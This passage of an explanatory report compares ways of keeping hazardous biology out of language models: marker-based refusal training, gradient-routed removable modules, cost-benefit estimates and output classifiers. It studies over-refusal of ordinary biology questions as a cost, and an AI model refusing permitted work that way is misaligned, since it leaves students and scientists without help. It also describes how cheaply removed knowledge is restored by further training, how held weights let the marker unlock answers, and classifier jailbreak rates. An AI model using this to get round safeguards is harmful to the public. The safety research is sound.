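In the first step, the model continues pretraining on biology papers and general text. A program inserts a special marker before each hazardous-looking sentence in the papers. It identifies these sentences by comparing each one with a group of laboratory terms, such as "plasmid" and "gain-of-function", and a group of clinical terms, such as "patient" and "mortality". The program marks about 40% of the sentences.

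In the second step, the model learns to answer 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions when the marker comes just before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when the marker is missing. After release, the company running the model leaves the marker out, so the model should refuse.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Plain refusal training uses the same refusals and general examples but no hazardous answers. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text.

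| Treatment | WMDP biology | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

The score of 17.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The low score doesn't mean the model has forgotten the subject, since it scored 80.4% in a separate test with the marker supplied, about the same as before the training.

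Token Inoculation was also more selective than plain refusal training. The model refused 33 of MMLU's 166 virology questions (20%) after Token Inoculation, compared with 97 (58%) after plain refusal training. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the results of plain refusal training varied greatly across its three runs.

### The cost to ordinary biology

The MMLU average covers biology, virology and all the subjects outside science and mathematics. The last group has by far the most questions. Lee and colleagues report the groups separately for a test in the normal chat format.

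| | Original model | Trained model, no marker | Trained model, with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 89.6% | 66.4% | 84.9% |
| Virology | 53.6% | 45.2% | 53.6% |
| Subjects outside science and mathematics | 79.4% | 89.2% | 89.1% |

Scores on ordinary biology fell by 23 points. About four-fifths of that loss disappeared when the marker was present, so the model had retained most of its biology knowledge but did not use it without the marker. It refused one in five biology questions. Scores outside the sciences rose by 10 points, probably because the training included thousands of other multiple-choice questions. A rise like that can offset the biology loss in an overall average.

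Needless refusals can hinder a biology student as much as missing knowledge does. But they are easier to fix, because the developer can change the refusal training without repeating pretraining.

The marking program makes mistakes much as a filter does. One paper in the training set discusses inherited immune disorders and the common Epstein–Barr virus. The program marked 7 of the paper's 18 sentences, including one that lists the immune cells that keep the virus under control. A sentence-level filter with the same threshold would have deleted that sentence. With marking, the model still learns the fact, though it may become less willing to discuss it. When the researchers lowered the threshold until the program marked 86% of sentences, the model's accuracy on virology questions fell.

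The method was also less effective without the markers in the first step. The model scored 36.9% on WMDP's biology questions instead of 17.9%, with slightly better accuracy on virology. The markers seem to help the model learn how far the refusals should extend, which fits Maini and colleagues' finding that labels work better before post-training.

Refusing also has an advantage over answering badly, because a wrong answer can still contain hazardous details. When Lee and colleagues asked hazardous questions without answer options, the RMU model refused almost none of them and got 91% wrong. At least one of three AI judges still found potentially useful hazardous details in 13.8% of its answers, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 45.0% for the original model. A filtered model without refusal training might also reach wrong conclusions but include a few correct details.

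### Does knowing more make refusals more selective?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it has to withhold. They measure precision with a score they call refusal selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses 90% of hazardous questions and 30% of benign ones scores 1 − 30/90, or 0.67. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0.

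The researchers varied what the model knew by changing the share of correct answers in the second step's hazardous examples, using five levels from 30% to 100%. They trained five models at each level and excluded one run because its refusal rates fell outside their limits. In the remaining 24 runs, models that answered more hazardous questions correctly with the marker present also tended to be more selective without it. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

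With 24 runs, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers assigned the share of correct answers at random, but they calculated the correlation from the knowledge each model ended up with, which also depends on chance during training. In a 15-run version with longer written answers, the correlation with final knowledge was 0.68, while the correlation with the assigned share was 0.52 and barely statistically significant. The 0.52 correlation is better evidence that the change in training caused the change in selectivity.

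The experiment also differs from filtering because its less knowledgeable models started from a model that knew the subject well and were then trained on wrong answers. Being taught falsehoods about a virus may affect a model's refusals quite differently from never having read about it.

Plain refusal training started from the same knowledgeable model, which still refused most virology questions afterward, so ignorance can't explain the excessive refusals. More likely, the training examples gave it little basis for distinguishing hazardous biology from the rest of biology. Adding ordinary virology questions with normal answers might have helped. In their cybersecurity experiment, Lee and colleagues did add about 3,000 harmless questions about computer security because they expected too many refusals without them.

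Lee and colleagues didn't compare their method with a model filtered from scratch, so their results don't show which approach gives better control. They also didn't test marking from the start of pretraining. The method depends on the company keeping the model's weights private. The model still refused 88.8% of hazardous questions when the marker was typed into them, but someone who has the weights can place the marker where it will take effect, so a developer of open-weight models could not rely on this method alone.

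### Which kinds of control need the removed text

| Task | Does the model need the removed text? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every question on a scientific subject | No, at least with token filtering | Rathi and Radford, refusal experiment |
| Tell apart fields within that subject | Probably, though the test used very small models | Rathi and Radford, probes |
| Refuse hazardous questions and answer harmless ones nearby | It may help, but no test compared a filtered model | Lee and colleagues |
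| Recognise abusive language | It clearly helps | Longpre and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues |
| Keep refusing after unrelated fine-tuning | It may help a little, but added safety examples help more | Maini and colleagues |

A developer who filters a scientific subject should therefore plan the refusals and the filter together. If the model has to answer questions about ordinary virology, that material has to stay in the corpus so that the model can learn the facts and distinguish them from the hazardous part. If the filter removes all of virology, the developer can probably expect no better than a model that refuses the whole field, which is still better than one that guesses.

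The developer could use the classifier that filtered the corpus, and the text it removed, to build a separate check on users' requests, so the model wouldn't always have to recognise hazardous material itself. The check would need further training, because a question looks different from a paper, and it would not protect an open-weight release.

A developer can measure how much a filter reduces control over refusals by giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same refusal training and then testing both. The test should include hazardous questions, harmless questions from the same field and unrelated requests, and it should count wrong answers separately from refusals. O'Brien and colleagues' biology models would be a useful starting point because they are public and have matched unfiltered versions, but they would first need training as assistants.

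## Keeping the removed knowledge for some users

If a filter removes all of virology, a vaccine researcher loses as much help from the model as an attacker does. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can avoid this by giving approved users a version with more of this knowledge. It can train a second copy on the removed text, let the model look that text up, or build the model so that the sensitive knowledge is stored in parts the developer can switch off.

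### A second copy trained on the removed text

Kyle O'Brien has proposed pretraining one model on filtered data and then making two copies of it. The public copy would get ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. O'Brien suggests it might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD. The developer would continue pretraining the other copy on the removed documents and offer it only to people who register in advance, such as biologists. Students and doctors who haven't registered would still lack access to the removed knowledge through the model.

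Rathi and Radford also suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one, and they expect the developer to be able to restore the missing content with fairly little extra training. They base this on their delayed-filter experiment, but those models were trained on medical text first and filtered text afterwards, while the full model would be trained on filtered text first and the removed content afterwards.

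Their fine-tuning tests are closer to what a developer would do. They trained filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model that had gone through unlearning, and the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many. Restoring medical knowledge took nearly nine times as much text after token filtering as after document filtering. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining.

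The Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much extra training it takes to restore removed knowledge. Their strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens of biology text, mixed with an equal amount of other text, to catch up in prediction loss. The total was about 180 million tokens, or 5% of the 3.7 billion used in pretraining. But this may not restore everything, and the researchers cite evidence that models learn a subject less well when they see its text only after pretraining.

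An attacker who has the filtered model's weights can retrain it too. The developer's main advantage is that it already has the removed documents, while the attacker has to find them. A filter that the developer can reverse with little retraining is therefore less useful for an open-weight release.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested branching by training a base model of 800 million parameters without text from four specialist fields, then training a separate copy on each field. They mixed in general text to keep each copy from losing its general knowledge. The copies performed about as well as models filtered separately from the start, but required a fifth of the total training compute. However, the developer has to keep every copy running, even one that only a few biologists use.

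Adapters reduce that cost by letting all users share one large model. The developer freezes the base model and trains a small set of additional weights for each field. In the same experiment, a model with a virology adapter predicted virology papers as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 95% of its training. But when the researchers switched on several adapters at once, performance generally fell. They also note that adapters suited their small specialist datasets but may not have room for what a model would learn from much more text.

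### A restricted reference database

The developer could also put the removed papers in a database that the filtered model can search only for approved users. This needs no further training, and the developer can correct a document or withdraw a user's access at any time. The approach relies on the model's ability to use information in its prompt.

No published experiment seems to have tested such a database. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could produce medical words when the prompt contained them but almost always used them incorrectly. Those models were small, and a larger one with a good grasp of general biology should do better. Still, using a passage is easier than understanding a field, and a virologist who asks why an experiment failed needs a model that can connect many papers, including some that the search didn't find. A developer could test how well the database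 makes up for the filtered training data by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same documents and research questions.

A developer could also offer the database alongside an open-weight model if it kept the database on its own servers. People could still give the model papers they had found themselves.

### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Gradient routing puts chosen knowledge in a known part of the model during pretraining, so that the developer can remove that part later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

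1. The developer reserves some of the model's weights for a subject, such as virology, and labels the training text by subject.
2. The model reads a passage and predicts each next token.
3. The training program calculates a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error.
4. The program multiplies each gradient by a mask. For a virology passage, the mask is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the others, so only the reserved weights change.
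5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for the public version.

In symbols, the change to a weight is

change = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient

If the mask is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. Values between 0 and 1 let the other weights learn a little from the passage.

Routing has an advantage over filtering when the labels are incomplete. Once the reserved weights have specialised in virology, unlabelled virology text tends to change them more than the other weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a 303-million-parameter model's internal activity. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

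Absorption helps if the additional material is hazardous, but it may also capture harmless knowledge. Removing this model's knowledge of California might also damage its knowledge of Oregon.

### Biology in a removable part

In their version, selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues reserved the weights of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in every layer for biology. Training on biology articles changed only these weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained the model normally on the remaining articles.

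The table shows what the 254-million-parameter model lost after the researchers deleted the biology part. A figure of 38% means the model was as good as an unfiltered one trained with 38% less compute. A negative figure means it did better than the unfiltered model.

| Method | General subjects | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | −10% | 7% | About 95% |
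| Also remove the three related subjects | −15% | 67% | About 95% |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it damaged knowledge of the related subjects much more than removing only the biology articles did. Absorption probably explains part of this. Medical articles contain biology, so some of what the model learned from them may have ended up in the part that the researchers deleted.

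The full version, with the biology part still in place, was also poor at biology. It only matched an unfiltered model trained with 85% less compute, so approved users would have gained little. When the researchers reserved more neurons and let biology articles change some shared weights, this compute penalty fell to 30%. But deleting the reserved part then removed somewhat less biology, with a penalty of 88% instead of 99%. The developer therefore has to choose between a more useful restricted version and a more thoroughly filtered public one.

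The method worked well despite missing labels when researchers used it to remove Spanish from a bilingual model. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models were tiny.

### GRAM's switchable modules

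Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on a version called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They give every layer of the model a small module for each sensitive field. Each layer adds the outputs of any active modules to that of its general part, so switching a module off removes its contribution.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, and training always updates the module. In Anthropic's short description, the general weights are frozen during this step, but in the more realistic experiments, training also updated them on about half of the specialist batches. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the general weights work well with or without it.

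The researchers first tried this on 2 million computer-written children's stories, using four of the 48 topics as stand-ins for sensitive fields. Each number in the table is a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same prediction loss as the model being measured. Unlearning here means training a finished model to be uncertain about the removed topics.

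| Method | General stories | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were close to those of separate filtering in every column. The copies and adapters did worse on general stories, probably because one training budget had to cover both the base model and the later training. Given a story opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about a small alien when the alien module was on and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

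The second experiment used models of 800 million parameters, trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four specialist fields, with 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each field had a module that could be switched on or off, giving 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues compared five of these with separately filtered models: the one with no modules on, and the four with a single module on. GRAM performed about as well as the filtered models on general text, the kept field and the removed fields. With the virology module on, it reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology.

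Virology performance stayed the same when all four modules were on, which is GRAM's clearest advantage over adapters. The paper doesn't seem to report results for the ten combinations of two or three modules. The developer can also turn a module partly on, and performance in its field rises smoothly as the module is turned up, without affecting performance on general text.

GRAM also did better than filtering when half the training text had no labels. With all modules off, a 400-million-parameter model had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed fields, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

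In the third experiment, the researchers trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and kept only virology. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed the other fields more effectively as models grew. The researchers ran each method only once at 2 billion parameters and once at 5 billion. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was unusually high, which they attribute to a change in how they trained that model.

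That change affected how the program combines gradients from small batches before updating the weights. In a single test at 200 million parameters, the new procedure raised GRAM's ratio from 0.94 to 0.99 on general text and from 0.75 to 1.11 on the kept field. Below 5 billion parameters, the scaling experiment used the new procedure for the unfiltered models and the old one for all the others, so the loss on general text at those sizes may be partly avoidable.

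Each of the four modules in the 800-million-parameter model adds about 49 million parameters, and together they add 197 million, or about 25%. At 5 billion parameters, the four modules add 1.4 billion, or 28%. Modules that are off need storage but no computation, so the public version takes no more computation to run than an ordinary model. The researchers shortened GRAM's training slightly so that its total compute matched the unfiltered model's.

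### How much a matching filter removed

GRAM closely matched filtering, but that is a limited achievement because the filtered models still had considerable knowledge of the removed fields. At 200 million parameters, GRAM with those fields switched off predicted text from them as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 69% of its training.

The likely reason is that the researchers labelled text by source. For example, they routed virology papers from one biomedical archive but treated all 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages as general text. Those pages came from FineWeb-Edu, which is about 9% medical, judging by Glarou and Jaggi's figures. They would therefore include 1.2 billion tokens of medical text, 30 times as much as all the virology papers, and some of it must be about viruses.

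A developer who wanted to remove virology more thoroughly would need to find and label those pages too, and would make the same errors as any filter. But the errors would do less harm, because a harmless paper that GRAM routes by mistake is still used to train the approved users' version, instead of being lost to everyone as it would be if a filter deleted it. Half of such papers are also used to train the general weights.

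### What else disappears with a module

Deleting the virology module also removes harmless virology knowledge, because the researchers routed whole papers to it without separating dangerous passages from ordinary ones. In their evaluation, they counted it as a success if the model became worse at predicting any virology paper.

Their example sentences show what kind of knowledge the model loses. One describes how the herpes virus lies dormant, a subject with obvious medical uses. With the module off, the model became worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly worse at grammar and common vocabulary. Switching the module on restored its ability to predict the technical words. The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often deletion leaves predictions of the other words intact.

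The effect on neighbouring subjects is harder to judge, because Roland and colleagues didn't separately test the other subjects that virology papers teach, such as immunology. Web pages made up 83% of their training text and code another 15%, so a loss in those subjects might not show up in the general average. Shilov and colleagues' 38% penalty is a reason to check, although GRAM lets the general weights learn more from specialist text and may therefore preserve more of this knowledge.

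The developer can adjust how much the general weights learn from specialist batches. Roland and colleagues tested this on the children's stories by varying the share of specialist batches that updated the general weights, from none to all. The compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on the kept topic. It also rose on removed topics, from 0.69 to 0.89, and fine-tuning then raised it to 0.97. More shared learning protects harmless knowledge but leaves more of the targeted knowledge in the model after the developer deletes the module.

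Users would lose less knowledge if the deleted module were narrower. The developer could route only papers on making viruses more transmissible to the module and leave the rest of virology in the general text. That requires a classifier that can tell the two apart, and some of the knowledge may be too entangled for any method to separate. Deleting a module can therefore still remove facts that harmless and dangerous work share. Token Inoculation avoids this by leaving the knowledge in the model and controlling when the model answers.

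### What remains untested

All of GRAM's main results measure next-token prediction. They don't show whether the public version can still help with a biology assignment, whether the approved version can plan a useful experiment, or what happens in post-training. If a developer taught the assistant to answer questions about viruses while the virology module was off, the general weights might learn some of the missing knowledge.

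The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens from each removed field, roughly 1.3% of the text from that field used to train the 800-million-parameter model. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text could recover some of the model's ability in that field, as with filtered models.

Nobody has reported testing GRAM at the scale of the largest models. Anthropic has not used it in any production Claude model and is not sure it ever will. GRAM has still attracted interest for open-weight releases, where a developer could delete the modules before publishing the weights. According to AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named it as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

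### Choosing between the options

| Option | Training cost | Benign loss for the public | Benign loss for approved users | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second full copy | One filtered run, plus about 5% per copy in one small test | Same as filtering | Probably small if the copy also trains on general text | Publish only the filtered copy |
| Adapters | One filtered run, plus a short run per field | Same as filtering | Small for one field, larger when combined | Publish without adapters |
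| Reference database | One filtered run | Same as filtering | Unknown: facts return, but understanding may not | Publish the model, keep the database |
| Selective gradient masking | One run | 5% in general subjects, 38% in related ones | 30–85% in biology, depending on settings | Delete the reserved part first |
| GRAM | One run, with 25–28% more parameters to store | About 1–6% on general text; neighbouring subjects not measured | About 2% on virology | Delete the modules first |

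For a developer with one sensitive field and one group of approved users, a second copy or an adapter seems the best choice today. Both use ordinary training methods, and the developer can add them after pretraining if demand appears. The developer can also keep a second copy on separate, better-protected computers, so someone who steals the public model doesn't get the restricted knowledge.

GRAM is more attractive when different users need different combinations of the removed fields. Covering all 16 combinations of four fields with full copies of the model would take 15 copies besides the public model, while GRAM needs four modules. But the developer must choose the fields before pretraining starts, and a routing mistake could mean repeating the whole run.

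## Weighing the losses against what filtering buys

Whether a filter is worth a small loss of biology knowledge depends on how much protection it gives and how many people ask the model about biology. A developer can estimate both the protection and the loss, but the protection is much harder to quantify.

### How long the protection lasts

O'Brien and colleagues report the strongest protection so far in ordinary language models. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of papers from the target domain, their filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered model on hazardous biology. Post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore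 unlikely to undo the filter's effect by accident.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of these models' pretraining text, and O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not very much. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run costs about $50, which they call the price of reversing the safeguard. The models withstood that run, so $50 is too low, but a somewhat longer run would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and a truly hazardous collection might take even more expertise.

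Filtering gave much weaker protection for protein models, where the missing data is public. Further training restored almost all of the lost performance on viral proteins. With the widest filter, this cost about $1 for a model of 150 million parameters, $14 for one of 650 million and between $47 and $79 for one of 3 billion. The $79 run used only about 0.4% as much compute as pretraining, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Maiwald and colleagues think the rising cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has tested this.

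A filter also does nothing about hazardous text that a user supplies. Kyle O'Brien thinks filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models because of both weaknesses, and that fixing them will take new science rather than scaling up known methods.

So filtering mainly stops people who use a model as released and lack the text or the skill to add what was filtered out. For anyone else, it adds some cost and delay. In estimating the benefit of filtering, a developer should count only the harm that the first group would have done, plus some value for delaying the others.

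### A formula for the cost

The losses add up as follows:

cost = N × (s₁ × v₁ × ℓ₁ + s₂ × v₂ × ℓ₂ + …) + G + F + T + p × R

N is the number of answers the model will give before the developer replaces it. For each benign field, s is the field's share of those answers, v is the value of a useful answer, and ℓ is the share of useful answers that filtering spoils. G is the cost of the extra compute needed to recover general ability, F is the cost of building and running the filter, and T is the cost of trial runs. The last term covers a mistake that the developer discovers only after the full training run, where p is the probability of such a mistake and R is the cost of repairing it.

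Published figures for s differ more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counts nearly 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, meaning research-oriented questions that take graduate-level expertise to answer. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts total use in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 17.5 billion a week, so advanced science and mathematics made up about 0.05% of use. But Briefly's *Anthropic Economic Index*, a summary of a report that Anthropic published in September 2025, gives science as about 7% of use on Claude.ai. The products differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definition, since a school student's question about cells is science but not advanced science. Neither figure isolates the fields closest to what a weapons filter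 removes, such as virology and toxicology, so a developer would have to count those questions in its own logs.

The value of an answer is even harder to measure, and token counts can be misleading. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude generally uses more tokens on tasks from better-paid occupations. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens. A short answer about a drug interaction can be very valuable. A developer that valued answers by length or revenue would therefore undervalue some of the fields that a biology or chemistry filter is most likely to damage.

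A fall in exam accuracy is a convenient stand-in for ℓ. If accuracy on ordinary biology drops from 80% to 77%, roughly 3% of all biology answers have gone from right to wrong. This is an approximation, because real questions are often harder than exam questions, and a confident wrong answer can be worse than no answer.

### Compute, trials and mistakes

A developer can work out G from effective compute. In the earlier example, offsetting a 0.5% rise in prediction loss took about 10% more compute.

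O'Brien and colleagues calculate that building and running their most compute-intensive filter took 0.83% as many operations as training the model. They also report that the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 that one training run needed. The chips must have done little calculation for most of that time, perhaps because they were waiting for text to load. A developer that rents chips by the hour pays for all of that time, so the count of operations understates the bill. Filtering's share should shrink for larger models, because filtering a given corpus takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the model trained on it.

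Trials can cost much more than the run they prepare for. O'Brien and colleagues' contract for all their pretraining cost about 15 times the earlier estimate of $31,000 for one model. It covered several filtered versions, and they may also have paid a higher hourly price.

A filtering mistake discovered late is easier to fix if the filter removed too much than if it removed too little. If it removed too much, the developer still has the removed documents and can train the model on them, which took about 5% of the original training in the small Wikipedia experiment described earlier. If it removed too little, further training can't reliably remove the knowledge, and the developer may have to repeat the whole run, where a long delay could cost more than the chips.

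### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a $50 million training run and wants to filter out text about biological and chemical weapons. Every input in this example is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Answers over the model's life | 20 billion |
| Share about ordinary biology and chemistry | 0.5% |
| Value of a useful answer | $0.50 |
| Answers in those fields that filtering spoils | 3% |
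| Extra compute to recover general ability | 1% of the run |
| Building and running the filter | 1% of the run |
| Trial runs | $0.5 million |
| Chance of having to repeat the run | 2% |

This is a fairly small service, since ChatGPT handled twenty billion answers in about eight days in mid-2025. About 100 million of the service's answers concern biology or chemistry, and filtering spoils 3 million of them, at a cost of $1.5 million. The extra compute, the filter and the trials cost $0.5 million each, and the risk of repeating the run adds $1 million, for a total of $4 million.

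To decide whether that cost is worth paying, the developer needs to estimate the benefit. Suppose a serious misuse of the model would do $10 billion of damage, and the filter lowers the chance of one by 1 in 2,000 over the model's life. The filter is then worth $5 million, slightly more than its $4 million cost. Nobody can measure that probability, but the developer can calculate that the filter must lower the chance by at least 1 in 2,500 to justify its cost. Biosecurity experts can at least discuss whether a reduction that large is plausible.

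### Where the decision changes

The next table shows the total cost, in millions of dollars, for other shares of use and other losses. The filter is worth having wherever the cost is below $5 million.

| Share of use | 1% of answers spoiled | 3% spoiled | 10% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.5% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 2% | 4.5 | 8.5 | 22.5 |
| 7% | 9.5 | 23.5 | 72.5 |

The costs that don't depend on use come to $2.5 million, which leaves $2.5 million for spoiled answers. The break-even point is therefore

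share of use × share spoiled = $2.5 million / (20 billion × $0.50) = 0.00025

or one spoiled answer in every 4,000 the model gives. If the fields make up 0.5% of use, the filter can spoil up to 5% of their answers. If it spoils 3%, the fields can make up about 0.8% of use.

The break-even point also determines how small a drop the developer's tests must be able to detect. At a share of 0.5%, they must detect a drop of 5 points in biology and chemistry, which takes about 800 questions with paired scoring and the error rates used earlier. At a share of 2%, the largest acceptable drop is 1.25 points, and detecting it takes about 12,600 questions. MMLU's 454 biology questions are too few even for the first case, so a finding of "no significant loss" on them would not be enough to decide whether to filter.

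General ability matters just as much. With the other inputs unchanged, the filter stops being worthwhile if recovering general ability takes more than 3% extra compute. That much compute offsets a rise in prediction loss of only 0.15%, for example from 2.000 to 2.003, which is close to the random difference between two training runs. If recovery took 10% more compute, the total cost would be $8.5 million. A developer could easily spend months measuring the loss in biology ability and miss this larger expense.

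Rare but valuable questions can also change the result, and an average over all biology questions would hide their effect. Suppose research questions close to the filtered subject make up 0.01% of use, a fifth of the share that OpenAI's figures imply for all advanced science and mathematics. That is 2 million answers. A filter removes research papers more often than textbooks, so suppose it spoils 20% of these answers, and that each good answer saves a scientist $20 worth of time. The loss is then $8 million, far more than the loss from all the everyday questions, and the total rises to $12 million.

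### Output classifiers for hosted models

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can check requests and answers instead of changing the training data. Anthropic checks them with Constitutional Classifiers, so named because it trains the classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a figure that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also gives.

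*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that costs much less to run. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange, which takes almost no extra computation. If the exchange looks suspicious, a stronger classifier examines both the request and the answer. More false alarms are acceptable from the probe because it only passes exchanges on and never refuses them. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak (a single strategy that works on many different questions).

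To apply these figures to the same example, assume that each answer costs one cent to produce and that a needless refusal loses the full 50 cents.

| Method | Harmless answers lost | Value lost | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, as in the example | 3 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| First-generation classifiers | 76 million | $38 million | $47 million | $85 million |
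| 2026 classifiers | 10 million | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |

The filter still causes slightly smaller losses than the new classifiers, though the table probably overstates the harm of a refusal. Someone who gets a refusal knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere, while someone who gets a poor answer from a filtered model may believe it. If a classifier refuses too often, Anthropic can also correct it without retraining the model.

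Despite the 0.05% figure, the loss may be sizeable in a few fields, because refusals are likely to be concentrated in subjects close to weapons. If all 10 million refusals were to the 100 million questions about biology and chemistry, the classifiers would block a tenth of those questions, compared with the 3% of answers that the filter spoils. Anthropic would need to publish refusal rates by field to show how concentrated the refusals are.

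A classifier can also catch dangerous answers that draw on text from a search tool or the user's prompt, which a filter cannot. A developer that hosts its own model will therefore likely need a classifier anyway, so a filter should be judged by what it adds to the classifier. If the classifier already prevents 95% of the harm that the filter would have prevented, the filter's benefit shrinks from $5 million to $250,000, which is less than its $4 million cost. Anthropic similarly chose to rely on classifiers.

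Theft could reverse this result, because a thief who has the model's weights can run it without the classifier. So could a larger possible harm. If a serious misuse would do $1 trillion of damage instead of $10 billion, even the remaining 5% of the filter's benefit would be worth $25 million. Filtering might also help a developer that hosts its model prove that the model is safe. O'Brien and colleagues note that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, whereas a classifier shows only that the ability is hard to reach.

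### Why open-weight models differ

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the output classifier. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to compare filtering the pretraining data with releasing an unfiltered model, building other safeguards into the weights, or not releasing the model at all. In the worked example, the filter keeps its full value of $5 million because there is no classifier to prevent most of the harm.

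Current practice partly reflects this difference. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed notable AI models used in biology. It found safeguards on 95% of the most advanced language models, mostly filters that work while the model is in use, but on only 1.4% of the specialised biology models. Specialised models with safeguards rarely filter requests or answers and more often filter the training data or use post-training.

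Because filtering is easy to undo, it protects open-weight models less, but it also does less harm to some legitimate users. If $80 of computing restores a protein model's performance on viral proteins, a vaccine laboratory can afford it as easily as an attacker can. The laboratory's model would become slightly worse on other proteins. In the models with 650 million parameters, restoring performance on viral proteins raised prediction loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than the filter itself had. A family doctor or a student is much less likely to retrain a model and would get worse answers.

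Open-weight developers also know less about how much their users lose from filtering. They don't see the questions people ask downloaded copies, so they have to estimate each field's share of use from surveys or from a hosted version of the model.

### Costs that fall on the public

When filtering makes an answer worse, most of the harm falls on the person who asked. A developer that counts only its own revenue will tend to filter too much, because a researcher who loses a week to a bad suggestion may keep paying the same subscription. Filtering's benefits also go largely to people other than the developer, since the victims of a released pathogen would mostly not be its customers. A comparison of the losses and benefits should therefore count the effects on everyone, even though the developer pays for the training.

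The number of scientists affected is growing. OpenAI reports that messages on advanced science and mathematics rose by about 47% during 2025, and that roughly 1.3 million people a week send them. They use ChatGPT to write code, analyse data, check derivations and review literature. A biology filter might not affect the coding help but make the model worse at reviewing literature. Developers could reduce this loss by giving approved researchers access to the removed knowledge, through a second copy of the model or removable modules. This wouldn't help scientists who fail to get approval or who work in countries where the developer doesn't offer such access.

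### The same tools can censor

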